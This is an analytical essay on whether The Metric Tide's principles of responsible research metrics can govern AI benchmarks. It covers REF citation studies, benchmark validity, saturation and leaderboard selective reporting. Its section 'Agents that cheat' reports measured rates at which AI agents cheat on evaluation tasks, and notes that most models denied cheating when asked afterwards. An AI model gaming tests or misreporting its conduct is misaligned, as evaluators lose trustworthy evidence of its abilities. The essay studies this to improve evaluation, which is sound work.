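# The Metric Tide's principles of responsible metrics as a model for governing AI evaluation

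## What The Metric Tide found and what it proposed

*The Metric Tide* (2015), by James Wilsdon, Liz Allen and colleagues, is the report of an independent British review of how numbers are used to judge academic research. It called the good use of such numbers "responsible metrics" and proposed five principles for it: robustness, humility, transparency, diversity and reflexivity.

The Metric Tide concerns universities, but evaluating them resembles evaluating AI models in one respect. Someone who wants to know how good a physics department is, or how well an AI model reasons, cannot observe this directly and relies on a score instead. How well the review's principles suit AI depends on what it found about such scores and how strong its evidence was.

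### The commission

Every few years the UK grades its universities' research. In the 2014 round, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), 36 panels of experts graded more than 190,000 pieces of work, or "outputs", four-fifths of them journal articles. At least two panel members generally assessed each output for originality, significance and rigour, on a scale from four stars (world-leading) down to one star, with "unclassified" below that. The panels gave four stars to 22% of outputs and three stars to 50%. These grades made up 65% of a department's result. The rest came from the effects of its research outside universities and from the environment it offered researchers.

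In April 2014 David Willetts, then minister for universities and science, announced a review of the role of metrics in research assessment. Its most practical question was whether indicators such as citation counts could replace the expert panels in a future REF. The review also had to consider university league tables, the gaming of indicators, and the effects of metrics on women and early-career researchers. It was supported by the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which distributed public research money to English universities. James Wilsdon, a professor of science and democracy at the University of Sussex, chaired the review. His steering group included the editor-in-chief of *Nature* and two specialists in the measurement of science, Mike Thelwall and Paul Wouters.

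Over fifteen months the group held six workshops and questioned members of the REF panels. It also received 153 written responses, 67 of them from universities. Most respondents were sceptical of a larger role for metrics. Many of those in favour hoped to cut the cost of the REF, but Wilsdon and colleagues doubted that metrics would do so soon. In 2014, 11 of the 36 panels had requested citation data, which universities spent considerable effort checking and correcting. Those panels used the data mostly to settle borderline cases.

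The Metric Tide prefers the word "indicator" to "metric", because "metric" suggests that someone has measured the thing itself. An indicator is a quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, on the presumption that the two are correlated. A citation count stands in for a paper's influence on other researchers, but a paper can influence people who never cite it, and it can be cited because it is controversial or wrong.

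### The five principles

The principles adapt an idea then current among research funders, "responsible research and innovation". It asks policymakers to anticipate the effects of research, to reflect on their own assumptions, and to deliberate with the people affected and respond to them. From this Wilsdon and colleagues derived responsible metrics, with the following definitions:

- Robustness means "basing metrics on the best possible data in terms of accuracy and scope".
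- Humility means recognising that numbers should support "qualitative, expert assessment" and not supplant it.
- Transparency means keeping the collection and analysis of data open, "so that those being evaluated can test and verify the results".
- Diversity means allowing for differences between fields, and using a range of indicators so that assessment supports many kinds of research and career.
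- Reflexivity means "recognising and anticipating the systemic and potential effects of indicators", and updating the indicators in response.

The review presents these principles as a distillation of earlier statements, chiefly the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) of 2013 and the Leiden Manifesto of 2015. DORA objects to judging research by the journal impact factor, an average of the citations a journal's articles receive. By July 2015 more than 12,300 individuals and 570 organisations had signed it, including only three UK universities. The Leiden Manifesto, which Wouters and four co-authors published in *Nature*, warns against letting numbers become the goal instead of a tool.

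Another argument for reflexivity is that a metric for excellent research fixes a definition of excellence, while excellence itself changes as new fields appear. An indicator can therefore fit past research well and still steer people away from work that does not resemble it.

### The correlation study

The principle of humility rests partly on new statistics. Earlier researchers could compare indicators only with the results of whole departments, because the REF's organisers destroy the grades of individual outputs before publishing the results. For the review, HEFCE's analysts used those grades in anonymised form. HEFCE's *The Metric Tide* (2015), a supplement that shares the main report's title, compares them with 15 indicators. Ten come from publication records, such as citation counts and the number of authors, and the other five come mostly from online activity, such as downloads and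 tweets.

The analysts could link 149,670 of 191,150 outputs (78%) to the data. Linking required a digital object identifier, a permanent code that publishers attach mainly to journal articles. Coverage therefore ranged from 100% in Chemistry to 17% in Classics, where only a quarter of outputs were journal articles. Even in well-covered fields, outputs without data earned four stars at different rates than outputs with data, so an assessor could not safely fill the gaps with averages.

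HEFCE measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same papers: 1 means that the orderings match, 0 that they have nothing to do with each other. Across the whole set, none of the 13 numerical indicators reached 0.4. (The other two sorted papers into categories and yield no such figure.) A selection:

| Indicator | All years | 2008 papers | 2013 papers |
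|---|---|---|---|
| SCImago Journal Rank (SJR) | 0.340 | 0.372 | 0.177 |
| Citation percentile (sign reversed) | 0.293 | 0.394 | 0.172 |
| Citations adjusted for field | 0.284 | 0.376 | 0.169 |
| Google Scholar citations | 0.273 | 0.357 | 0.247 |
| Citation count | 0.246 | 0.382 | 0.154 |
| Tweets | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.153 |

Plain citation counts correlated with grades much more strongly for older papers. The correlation was 0.382 for papers from 2008 but 0.154 for papers from 2013, which had had little time to collect citations. Funders need to judge recent work as much as old work, so the 2008 figures mostly show how the indicators perform under the most favorable conditions.

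A simple prediction test shows what a correlation of 0.382 means in practice. HEFCE predicted four stars for every 2008 paper with at least 41 citations, a cut-off that selected about as many papers as the panels had given that grade. The rule selected 4,930 of the 21,060 papers, and 2,495 of those had received four stars. Its precision, the share of its four-star predictions that were right, was therefore 2,495/4,930 = 50.6%. The panels had awarded four stars to 5,040 papers in all, so the rule's sensitivity, the share of four-star papers it found, was 2,495/5,040 = 49.5%. Picking papers at random would have been right about 24% of the time. The rule did better than chance, but a funder who relied on it would have missed about half of the four-star papers and rewarded nearly as many lower-rated papers instead.

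In Clinical Medicine, citation counts correlated with grades at 0.676, the highest figure for that indicator in any field, and the rule identified 93.3% of the top papers. But its precision was only 48.8%, slightly lower than across all fields, probably because medical papers attract many citations, so a cut-off chosen for all fields lets in many ordinary ones. In History, the same cut-off identified no four-star papers. Citation percentiles did better in Clinical Medicine, with a precision of 74.7%, though they missed about a third of the top papers. No indicator had a precision much above 75%, even in the field where it correlated most strongly with the grades.

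SJR, which scores the journal rather than the paper, had the highest overall correlation, 0.340, even though the REF's organisers had told panels not to consult journal-level metrics. Pooling the years exaggerates SJR's lead, since three measures of a paper's own citations did slightly better for 2008 papers alone. In Economics, however, SJR reached 0.751, the highest correlation for any indicator in any field. Perhaps good journals select good papers, or perhaps panel members took a journal's name as a sign of quality. HEFCE's figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. Selby and Firth (2023), in *Judging a book by its cover*, take up the second and mention long-standing rumours that panels used lists of four-star journals. They argue that if a department's result depended only on where it published, the REF would be measuring prestige.

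### Why a high correlation would not settle the matter

Wilsdon and colleagues consider a strong correlation necessary for replacing peer review, but even much higher correlations would not have been sufficient for them, because the REF is also used to account for public spending and to inform universities of their weaknesses, as well as to divide money.

Citations and grades are also not fully independent. Both come from the same academic communities, and a reviewer may already know that a paper is highly cited. Some of the agreement between the two may come from reviewers being influenced by citation counts.

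I think of the behavioural problem as harder still to fix with better data.

The 2014 correlations come from a system in which citations had little effect on funding. Once citations decide funding, researchers have a reason to trade them in "citation clubs" or to split one study into several papers, and the 2014 correlations no longer predict how well the indicator will work.

### The objection from departments

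The main criticism of the study accepts its figures and disputes their relevance. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, point out that the REF does not fund single papers. It reports results by department, and in 2017–18 HEFCE distributed about £685 million on the strength of output grades. If citations overrate one paper and underrate another, the errors may cancel in the department's total. Agreement should therefore be tested on departments. (Waltman was a co-author of the Leiden Manifesto, so this is not a complaint from someone indifferent to the misuse of metrics.)

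For each department, they compared the share of its papers that ranked among the 10% most cited in their field and year with the share that the panels gave four stars. The table shows their correlations beside HEFCE's for single papers. The last two columns give the median change a department would see if metrics replaced the panels, first in its four-star share and then in its number of four-star outputs, which roughly tracks its funding.

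| Field | Correlation, single papers | Correlation, departments | Change in share (points) | Change in number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.608 | 0.86 | 2.8 | 12.1 |
| Clinical Medicine | 0.676 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| Public Health | 0.394 | 0.83 | 3.0 | 15.8 |
| Chemistry | 0.609 | 0.83 | 4.3 | 23.2 |
| Economics | 0.333 | 0.89 | 5.9 | 27.4 |
| Biological Sciences | 0.589 | 0.69 | 9.0 | 31.8 |
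| Computer Science | 0.484 | 0.49 | 7.3 | 46.1 |
| Mathematical Sciences | 0.291 | 0.39 | 5.9 | 33.4 |
| Sociology | 0.131 | 0.27 | 4.8 | 25.9 |

The two columns of correlations are not strictly comparable. HEFCE calculated rank correlations using raw citation counts for 2008 papers, while Traag and Waltman adjusted citations for field and used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Still, the increase in Economics and Public Health is large enough to matter despite these differences. Computer Science shows almost no increase, perhaps because Traag and Waltman's database covered only 61% of the outputs in that field.

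Whether a 12% change in Physics is large depends on how far a second set of panels would have departed from the first. No data on this existed for the REF, so Traag and Waltman modelled it. They gave each paper a true value *v* and assumed that reviewers perceive *p* = *v* × *ε*, where *ε* is a random error that averages 1. A paper earns four stars when *p* exceeds a fixed threshold. They repeated the grading 1,000 times with small errors and 1,000 times with large ones. In many fields these errors alone changed a department's four-star total by 10 to 15%. In Physics, then, the results from metrics differed from the panels' results about as much as a second set of panels' results might have, and Clinical Medicine and Public Health came fairly close to this. The conclusion depends on the assumed size of the errors. The medians also hide some much larger changes for individual departments.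 By citations, Oxford's physicists would have had 22% fewer four-star outputs and Aberystwyth's 255% more.

Evidence from Italy, where the research agency collected data on agreement between reviewers, supports the same conclusion. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (2020) finds that metrics agree better with reviewers, and reviewers with each other, for institutions than for single papers. But as *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) points out, a test on single articles is justified if an agency wants to treat metrics and peer review as interchangeable at that level. Later evidence on single articles supports HEFCE's position. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compares field-adjusted citations with provisional grades from the 2021 REF for 87,739 articles. The correlations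 ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across 34 fields, and no field had a citation level above which every paper was excellent.

The objection therefore holds for a few fields and for one purpose, dividing money among departments. It does not justify using citation counts to decide whom to hire, because errors about a single person do not average out as they do across a department. Traag and Waltman see the attraction of abolishing the panels, since the 2014 REF cost about £246 million, but they do not propose it because they expect that researchers would start to pursue the metric.

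### The fallibility of peer review

All of these comparisons use the panels' grades as the right answer, but Wilsdon and colleagues admit that the grades may be wrong. They call peer review the "least worst form of academic governance". It is slow and expensive, and reviewers often disagree, tend to favour prestigious institutions and dominant schools of thought, and are not very good at spotting errors or fraud. Heavy workloads probably make these problems worse. Thelwall and colleagues estimate that each assessor in the 2021 round had about 370 outputs to score in roughly a year.

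In HEFCE's data, women in a few fields, including Computer Science and Economics, were less likely than men to receive four stars for papers with the same metric scores. Bias in the panels is a real possibility, though the figures do not establish it. The pattern could also arise if the metrics overrated women's papers, but research that the review cites suggests that they underrate them, since papers with women in the leading author positions receive fewer citations.

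### The recommendations

The review rejected a REF run on metrics alone as insufficiently "robust, defensible or desirable". It also declined to recommend frequent metric-based assessments with a full peer review every ten years or so. It advised keeping the panels and giving them more data.

The Metric Tide makes 20 recommendations in five groups. The largest group covers the leadership and management of research. It recommends that universities publish principles for their use of indicators, that hiring panels state their criteria and leave out journal-level metrics, and that producers of league tables be more open about their methods. Six recommendations on data infrastructure promote permanent identifiers for researchers, institutions and outputs. Two concern better use of data that funders and government already hold. For the next REF, the review recommends using numbers to inform the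 judgement of outputs, setting guidelines for the use of numbers in impact case studies, and providing more data on research environments, along with at least the size of the department. The last group, on coordination and evidence, calls for more research on research, an annual "Bad Metric" prize and a national forum, which became the Forum for Responsible Research Metrics. A follow-up review revisited responsible metrics in 2022.

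### Terms from AI evaluation

AI researchers have their own terms for indicators and how they fail. An evaluation is any structured test of an AI model or system. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare models, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers, which inflates its score. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure, and the concept applies equally to citation counts. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, as happens with citation clubs.

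## The case for carrying over robustness, diversity and reflexivity

AI benchmarks share several weaknesses that Wilsdon and colleagues found in research indicators. Many measure something narrower than their names suggest, developers choose which results to advertise, and a good benchmark can stop being useful within two years. These weaknesses make a strong case for applying robustness, diversity and reflexivity to AI. The researchers who documented them do not describe them in The Metric Tide's terms, so this is an analogy between separate literatures.

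### Robustness

HEFCE could test citation counts against the grades that expert panels had given the same papers. AI researchers rarely have a comparable standard. No panel has graded how well each model reasons, so nobody can check a reasoning benchmark against such grades. Researchers instead examine how people build benchmarks and justify their conclusions.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an AI model screened those down to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the 522, kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

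Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school arithmetic word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. They judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, though models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They are more doubtful that a GSM8K score measures logical reasoning in general.

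Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Such estimates and tests matter because many published leads are small. On a test of 200 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be luck.

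Other faults are harder to spot. AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers.

These figures describe what authors reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its authors never argued that it was. The experts' judgements were also somewhat unreliable. On 46 papers that two experts coded separately, agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

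Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, collected criticisms instead of benchmarks. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024. They sort the faults into nine groups:

- poor collection and documentation of data
- weak construct validity
- neglect of the social setting in which people use AI
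- narrow scope, with most tests covering text and, in safety, English
- commercial and competitive motives
- gaming, including contamination
- authority that a benchmark gains through citation and habit
- saturation
- risks that nobody has foreseen.

The review was based on a search for critical papers, so it cannot establish how common these faults are. It does contain clear cases of serious ones. One model seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, but most of the positive images showed a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition. When researchers removed those images, the model's performance fell by more than 20%. In another case, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from a programming-contest site if they dated from before 5 September 2021 but solved none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers to the earlier ones.

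Eriksson and colleagues also find that a benchmark often becomes a standard because the model released with it became popular, and that later researchers cite it because earlier ones did. They conclude that policymakers cannot rely on citation counts to decide which benchmarks to trust. Citation counts also did poorly at identifying four-star papers.

### When a ranking can be right though the scores are wrong

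The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of these criticisms but still defends benchmarks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that competition on imperfect benchmarks has been the main way machine learning advances. His chief example is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, which supported improvements for nearly a decade. Models kept improving even though researchers put the test questions on the internet and competed on them for years, when according to statistical theory the questions should have been kept secret.

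Hardt's explanation is that a model's accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models tends to stay the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

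Suppose a model's score is its real ability plus some inflation from familiarity with the test. The weaker of two models will then score higher if its extra inflation exceeds the stronger model's real lead. For example, say model A should score 70 and model B should score 65. If both gain 10 points, they score 80 and 75, so the order is right although both scores are wrong. If B gains 10 points and A gains only 2, B scores 75 and A scores 72.

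ImageNet came with its own training data, so competitors prepared for the test in much the same way. Developers of language models train them on huge collections of web text, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it resembled the test. Hardt considers this a threat to the rankings themselves. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before the test, to prepare them equally. Outsiders can do this only if the developer lets them train the model further.

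His historical argument is also hard to test, because nobody can rerun the 2010s without ImageNet. He calls the success of benchmarks more hindsight than a scientific lesson. Eriksson and colleagues cite work arguing that benchmark competition favored methods that improve with more data and computing power, and so contributed to the decline of other approaches to AI after about 2014. Wilsdon and colleagues likewise worried about metrics that fix one definition of excellence.

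Still, I find Hardt's defence persuasive when a developer is choosing between two designs. The developer needs to know only which is better, and a crude test may be enough for that. A regulator deciding whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous needs to know how capable it is, which a ranking can't show. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Traag and Waltman made a similar point about citations, which may be good enough for funding departments in some fields but too crude for judging single papers. Robustness therefore carries over, but how robust a benchmark needs to be depends on the decision.

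### Diversity

Developers of AI models already use a wide range of indicators. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba.

Few of these benchmarks allow anyone to compare models across companies. Of the total, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared with only one release. The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in only 16.0%.

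The benchmarks that developers do share cover a narrower range. Baack and colleagues class ten of the 15 most popular as at least partly tests of mathematics. They also examined the five leading benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. Every question in one, GPQA Diamond, is about chemistry, physics or biology. In another, Humanity's Last Exam, 41% of the questions are mathematical and 9% come from the humanities and social sciences. Across all five, science is the largest field, with 30.4% of the questions, about a third of them in mathematics. Art and design account for 3.1%.

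None of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias or safety. However, Baack and colleagues excluded model cards, the more technical documents that accompany a release, where developers usually report such results. Their finding therefore concerns what developers advertise, and developers may well test for more.

The principle of diversity is difficult to apply to AI evaluation because a developer with hundreds of benchmarks to choose from can pick the flattering ones. If two equally good models are compared on 20 independent benchmarks, and each has an even chance of winning on any of them, each developer has a more than 99% chance of having at least five wins to publish. Even a weaker model, with a 30% chance on each benchmark, will win at least five about 76% of the time. Real benchmarks overlap, which changes these figures, but a list of wins is weak evidence if the developer chose it after seeing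 the results.

Developers can also choose how to label a result. LiveCodeBench is a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek and Mistral listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks as "narrative devices" more than as standard measurements. However, they could not see unpublished results, and a company selling a programming tool has legitimate reasons to use different tests from one selling a translator. Their figures show that selective reporting would be easy, but not how much of it happens.

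Universities had less freedom in the REF, whose organisers decided which data the panels could use. An AI version of the principle would similarly need someone other than the developer to choose a broad set of tests in advance and publish every result.

A broad set of tasks creates a further problem if the organisers combine the results into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task casts a vote. He argues that more varied tasks necessarily make the ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model.

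Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and B beats A on two, and the organisers add up each model's places, with the lowest total winning. A has 1+1+1+2+2 = 7 and B has 2+2+2+1+1 = 8, so A wins. Now a weak model, C, enters. It comes last on the first three tasks but finishes between B and A on the other two. B still has 8, but A now has 1+1+1+3+3 = 9, so B wins, although neither A nor B has changed. If A had beaten B on every task, no newcomer could have reversed their order. Such a reversal is possible only when the models' order varies between tasks, and a diverse set of tasks is meant to capture that variation.

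Averaging the raw scores would avoid this reversal, but tasks with widely spread scores would then dominate the average. It is better to publish the scores separately and let users weigh them for their own purposes, since a hospital and a software company have no reason to rank models the same way.

### Reflexivity

Reflexivity includes updating indicators, and the need for this is plain from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who studied saturation in 60 widely used text benchmarks. To measure it, they take the gap between the best score and the fifth best and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio *R*. The saturation index is

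*S* = exp(−*R*²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference between the age groups was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions secret also made no detectable difference, but only four benchmarks had secret questions.

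The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate noise. The usual standard error shrinks as the number of questions, *n*, grows, which would have made a few very large benchmarks look almost free of noise, so they replaced *n* with its square root. If the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 88%, their method treats it as a test of 100 questions and gives an index of about 0.82, which counts as saturated. With the full 10,000 questions, the index would be practically zero. When they used the full number on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

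The index also doesn't show why the leading models' scores are so close together. The models may have mastered the task, in which case the benchmark has served its purpose, or they may have reached a limit in the test itself. Akhtar and colleagues mention SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark in which OpenAI found some checks that rejected correct solutions.

The speed of AI progress makes revision urgent. The REF's organisers published results in 2014 and next in 2022, a workable interval because citation habits change slowly. Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, have changed much faster. When the forecasting survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* began, the best score was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3 model. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7%, close to the median forecast of 40%.

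Other forecasts underestimated AI progress. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits that his projections were too low and finds that professional forecasters and the public had underestimated progress even more. A committee that set its review dates by such forecasts would probably have acted too late.

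Fixed review dates therefore suit AI poorly. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that the creators of a benchmark decide at the outset when they will revise, expand or retire it, for instance once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable. This keeps the principle of reflexivity but ties review to a condition instead of a date. The drawback is that each replacement interrupts the record people use to compare new models with old ones.

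Replacements are also getting harder to make. Hardt warns that researchers are running out of ways to test models as the models overtake their human evaluators. AI judges are of limited help because they favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this bias, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

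Revision also requires people to act on known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in that year's announcements came after this report. If mentions were spread evenly, about half would fall in the second half of the year, so the criticism seems to have had little effect on developers.

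### Agents that cheat

Researchers can game the assessment of a paper. In AI evaluation, the system being assessed can also cheat. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps on its own, can do so during a test even if no one at the developer intended it.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker records how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has measured 20 models, averaging each one's rate over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with tracker figures that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported.

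| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the same problem in all of AISI's tests of what models can do. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates in AISI's cybersecurity tests included 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. Most models would not admit to cheating when asked afterwards. The cheating rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks differ.

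AISI notes that a model that exploits a flaw in a difficult task may appear to have a capability it lacks. The differences between models matter as much as the cheating itself. If every agent cheated equally often and gained equally from it, their ranking might not change, as in the calculation with models A and B. But the rates run from under 1% to over 60%, so the ranking is unlikely to hold on any test where cheating raises scores and goes unnoticed. Gray Swan's rates do not measure how many points a model would gain by cheating on an ordinary benchmark, since that depends on the opportunities the benchmark offers and how closely anyone checks.

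Wilsdon and colleagues could assume that people would adapt to an indicator between one assessment and the next, which left time to notice this and revise the rules. An AI agent can exploit a flaw during the assessment itself, so evaluators have to inspect what the agent did in each run before they count its score.

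## The case for rewriting transparency and humility

Transparency and humility are harder to apply to AI because both depend on conditions in universities. The Metric Tide proposed transparency for researchers whose careers could suffer from a bad number, and humility for a profession that already trusted peer review. The companies that build the leading AI models are seldom as vulnerable as those researchers, and AI has no established equivalent of peer review.

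### Whom openness protects

Wilsdon and colleagues wanted open data and methods so that the people under evaluation could check their results. A researcher with a wrong citation count can then find the error and complain. An AI developer usually knows more than its evaluators do, including what went into the training data, how many versions of a model it tried and which scores it kept back. Customers, regulators and the public, however, have to take a published score on trust.

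*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, shows how much transparency matters. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the organisers use the votes to rank the models. The study found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

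Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions are each scored with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. New votes after the release would remove that error, but not the advantage of trying 27 different versions and keeping the one voters like most.

Large developers also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. When they raised the share of arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

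LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that it had published its policy on private testing and that any developer could use it. It argued that a developer that chooses to submit more models than others does not treat them unfairly. It also disputed some of the statistics and pointed out that the training experiment measured performance on ArenaHard, not on the leaderboard itself. Many of the study's authors worked at Cohere, a competing developer, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. But LMArena's reply does not solve the main problem, which is that a user who sees one score cannot know whether it was the only attempt or the best of 27.

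Private testing could almost count as exemplary transparency under the review's wording, since Meta could test and verify its results 27 times. A version of the principle for AI would have to let outsiders test and verify results too, starting with disclosure of the number of attempts behind each score. The original right of evaluated parties to check their results is still worth keeping, because it also protects small developers, who were at a disadvantage on the leaderboard.

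### Secret questions and public procedures

Openness about data creates a further problem in AI, because published test questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. Research assessment differs in this respect, since a physicist who learns how assessors will count citations cannot use that knowledge to improve the quality of an old paper.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, propose keeping questions secret while they are in use but making public everything about how the benchmark is run, including who governs it, how experts write the questions, who those experts are, how the organisers check for contamination, and when they retire questions that have become too easy.

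They argue that a question best distinguishes the strongest models when its difficulty, *θ*, is close to their capability, *c*, because all of them answer much easier questions correctly and fail much harder ones. As *c* rises, only a few experts can write useful questions, so any lost to contamination are hard to replace.

The case for secrecy comes from a second part of the model, which describes how a benchmark's validity *B* changes from one period to the next:

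*B*ₜ₊₁ = [1 − *δ*(*c*, *z*)]*B*ₜ + *A*(*H*, *I*, *a*).

Here *δ* is the share of validity lost in each period. It rises with the models' capability and with *z*, their exposure to the questions. *A* is the validity that the organisers restore, which rises with their access to experts *H*, their investment *I* and their accountability *a*. Esposito and Zhang assume that publishing questions raises *z*, and that publishing procedures and independence from developers both raise *a*. It follows that open questions lower validity and open procedures raise it, but both conclusions are built into the assumptions, and the paper has no data on either.

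Its data concern the pay of more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, and come from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. On the hardest quarter of tasks, the premium over their usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher than on the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that people who can write hard questions are scarce, but has no bearing on whether secrecy keeps a test valid. The saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues does not settle that question either, because it included too few secret benchmarks.

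The model also leaves out a benefit of open questions, which is that outsiders can find and repair faults in them. FutureHouse could challenge the answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because it could read the questions. Suppose a benchmark starts a period with a validity of 100, loses 20% if its questions are secret or 40% if they are public, and regains 15 points through the organisers' own work. It ends at 95 if the questions are secret and 75 if they are public. But if outside readers repair faults worth another 25 points, the public benchmark ends at 100. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that open questions may make results easier to reproduce, but no term in their equation represents this possibility.

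Their compromise still looks better than either extreme. Organisers could let a few outside experts inspect the live questions in confidence and publish each batch when they retire it, though any errors that only the public catches would then be found after the scores had been used. Disclosing procedures causes no contamination, and organisers could disclose much more about them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October 2026. It rated one as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

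Secrecy also makes the organisers' independence more important. Esposito and Zhang point out that a developer with influence over a benchmark can benefit its own models without altering any scores. It can favour questions that suit them, and nobody outside will see the questions left out.

### When the developer controls the evidence

Evidence inside the companies is the hardest to open up. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

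The study concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers can see some of the basis for this. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that scores were growing at 1.9 times their former pace (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

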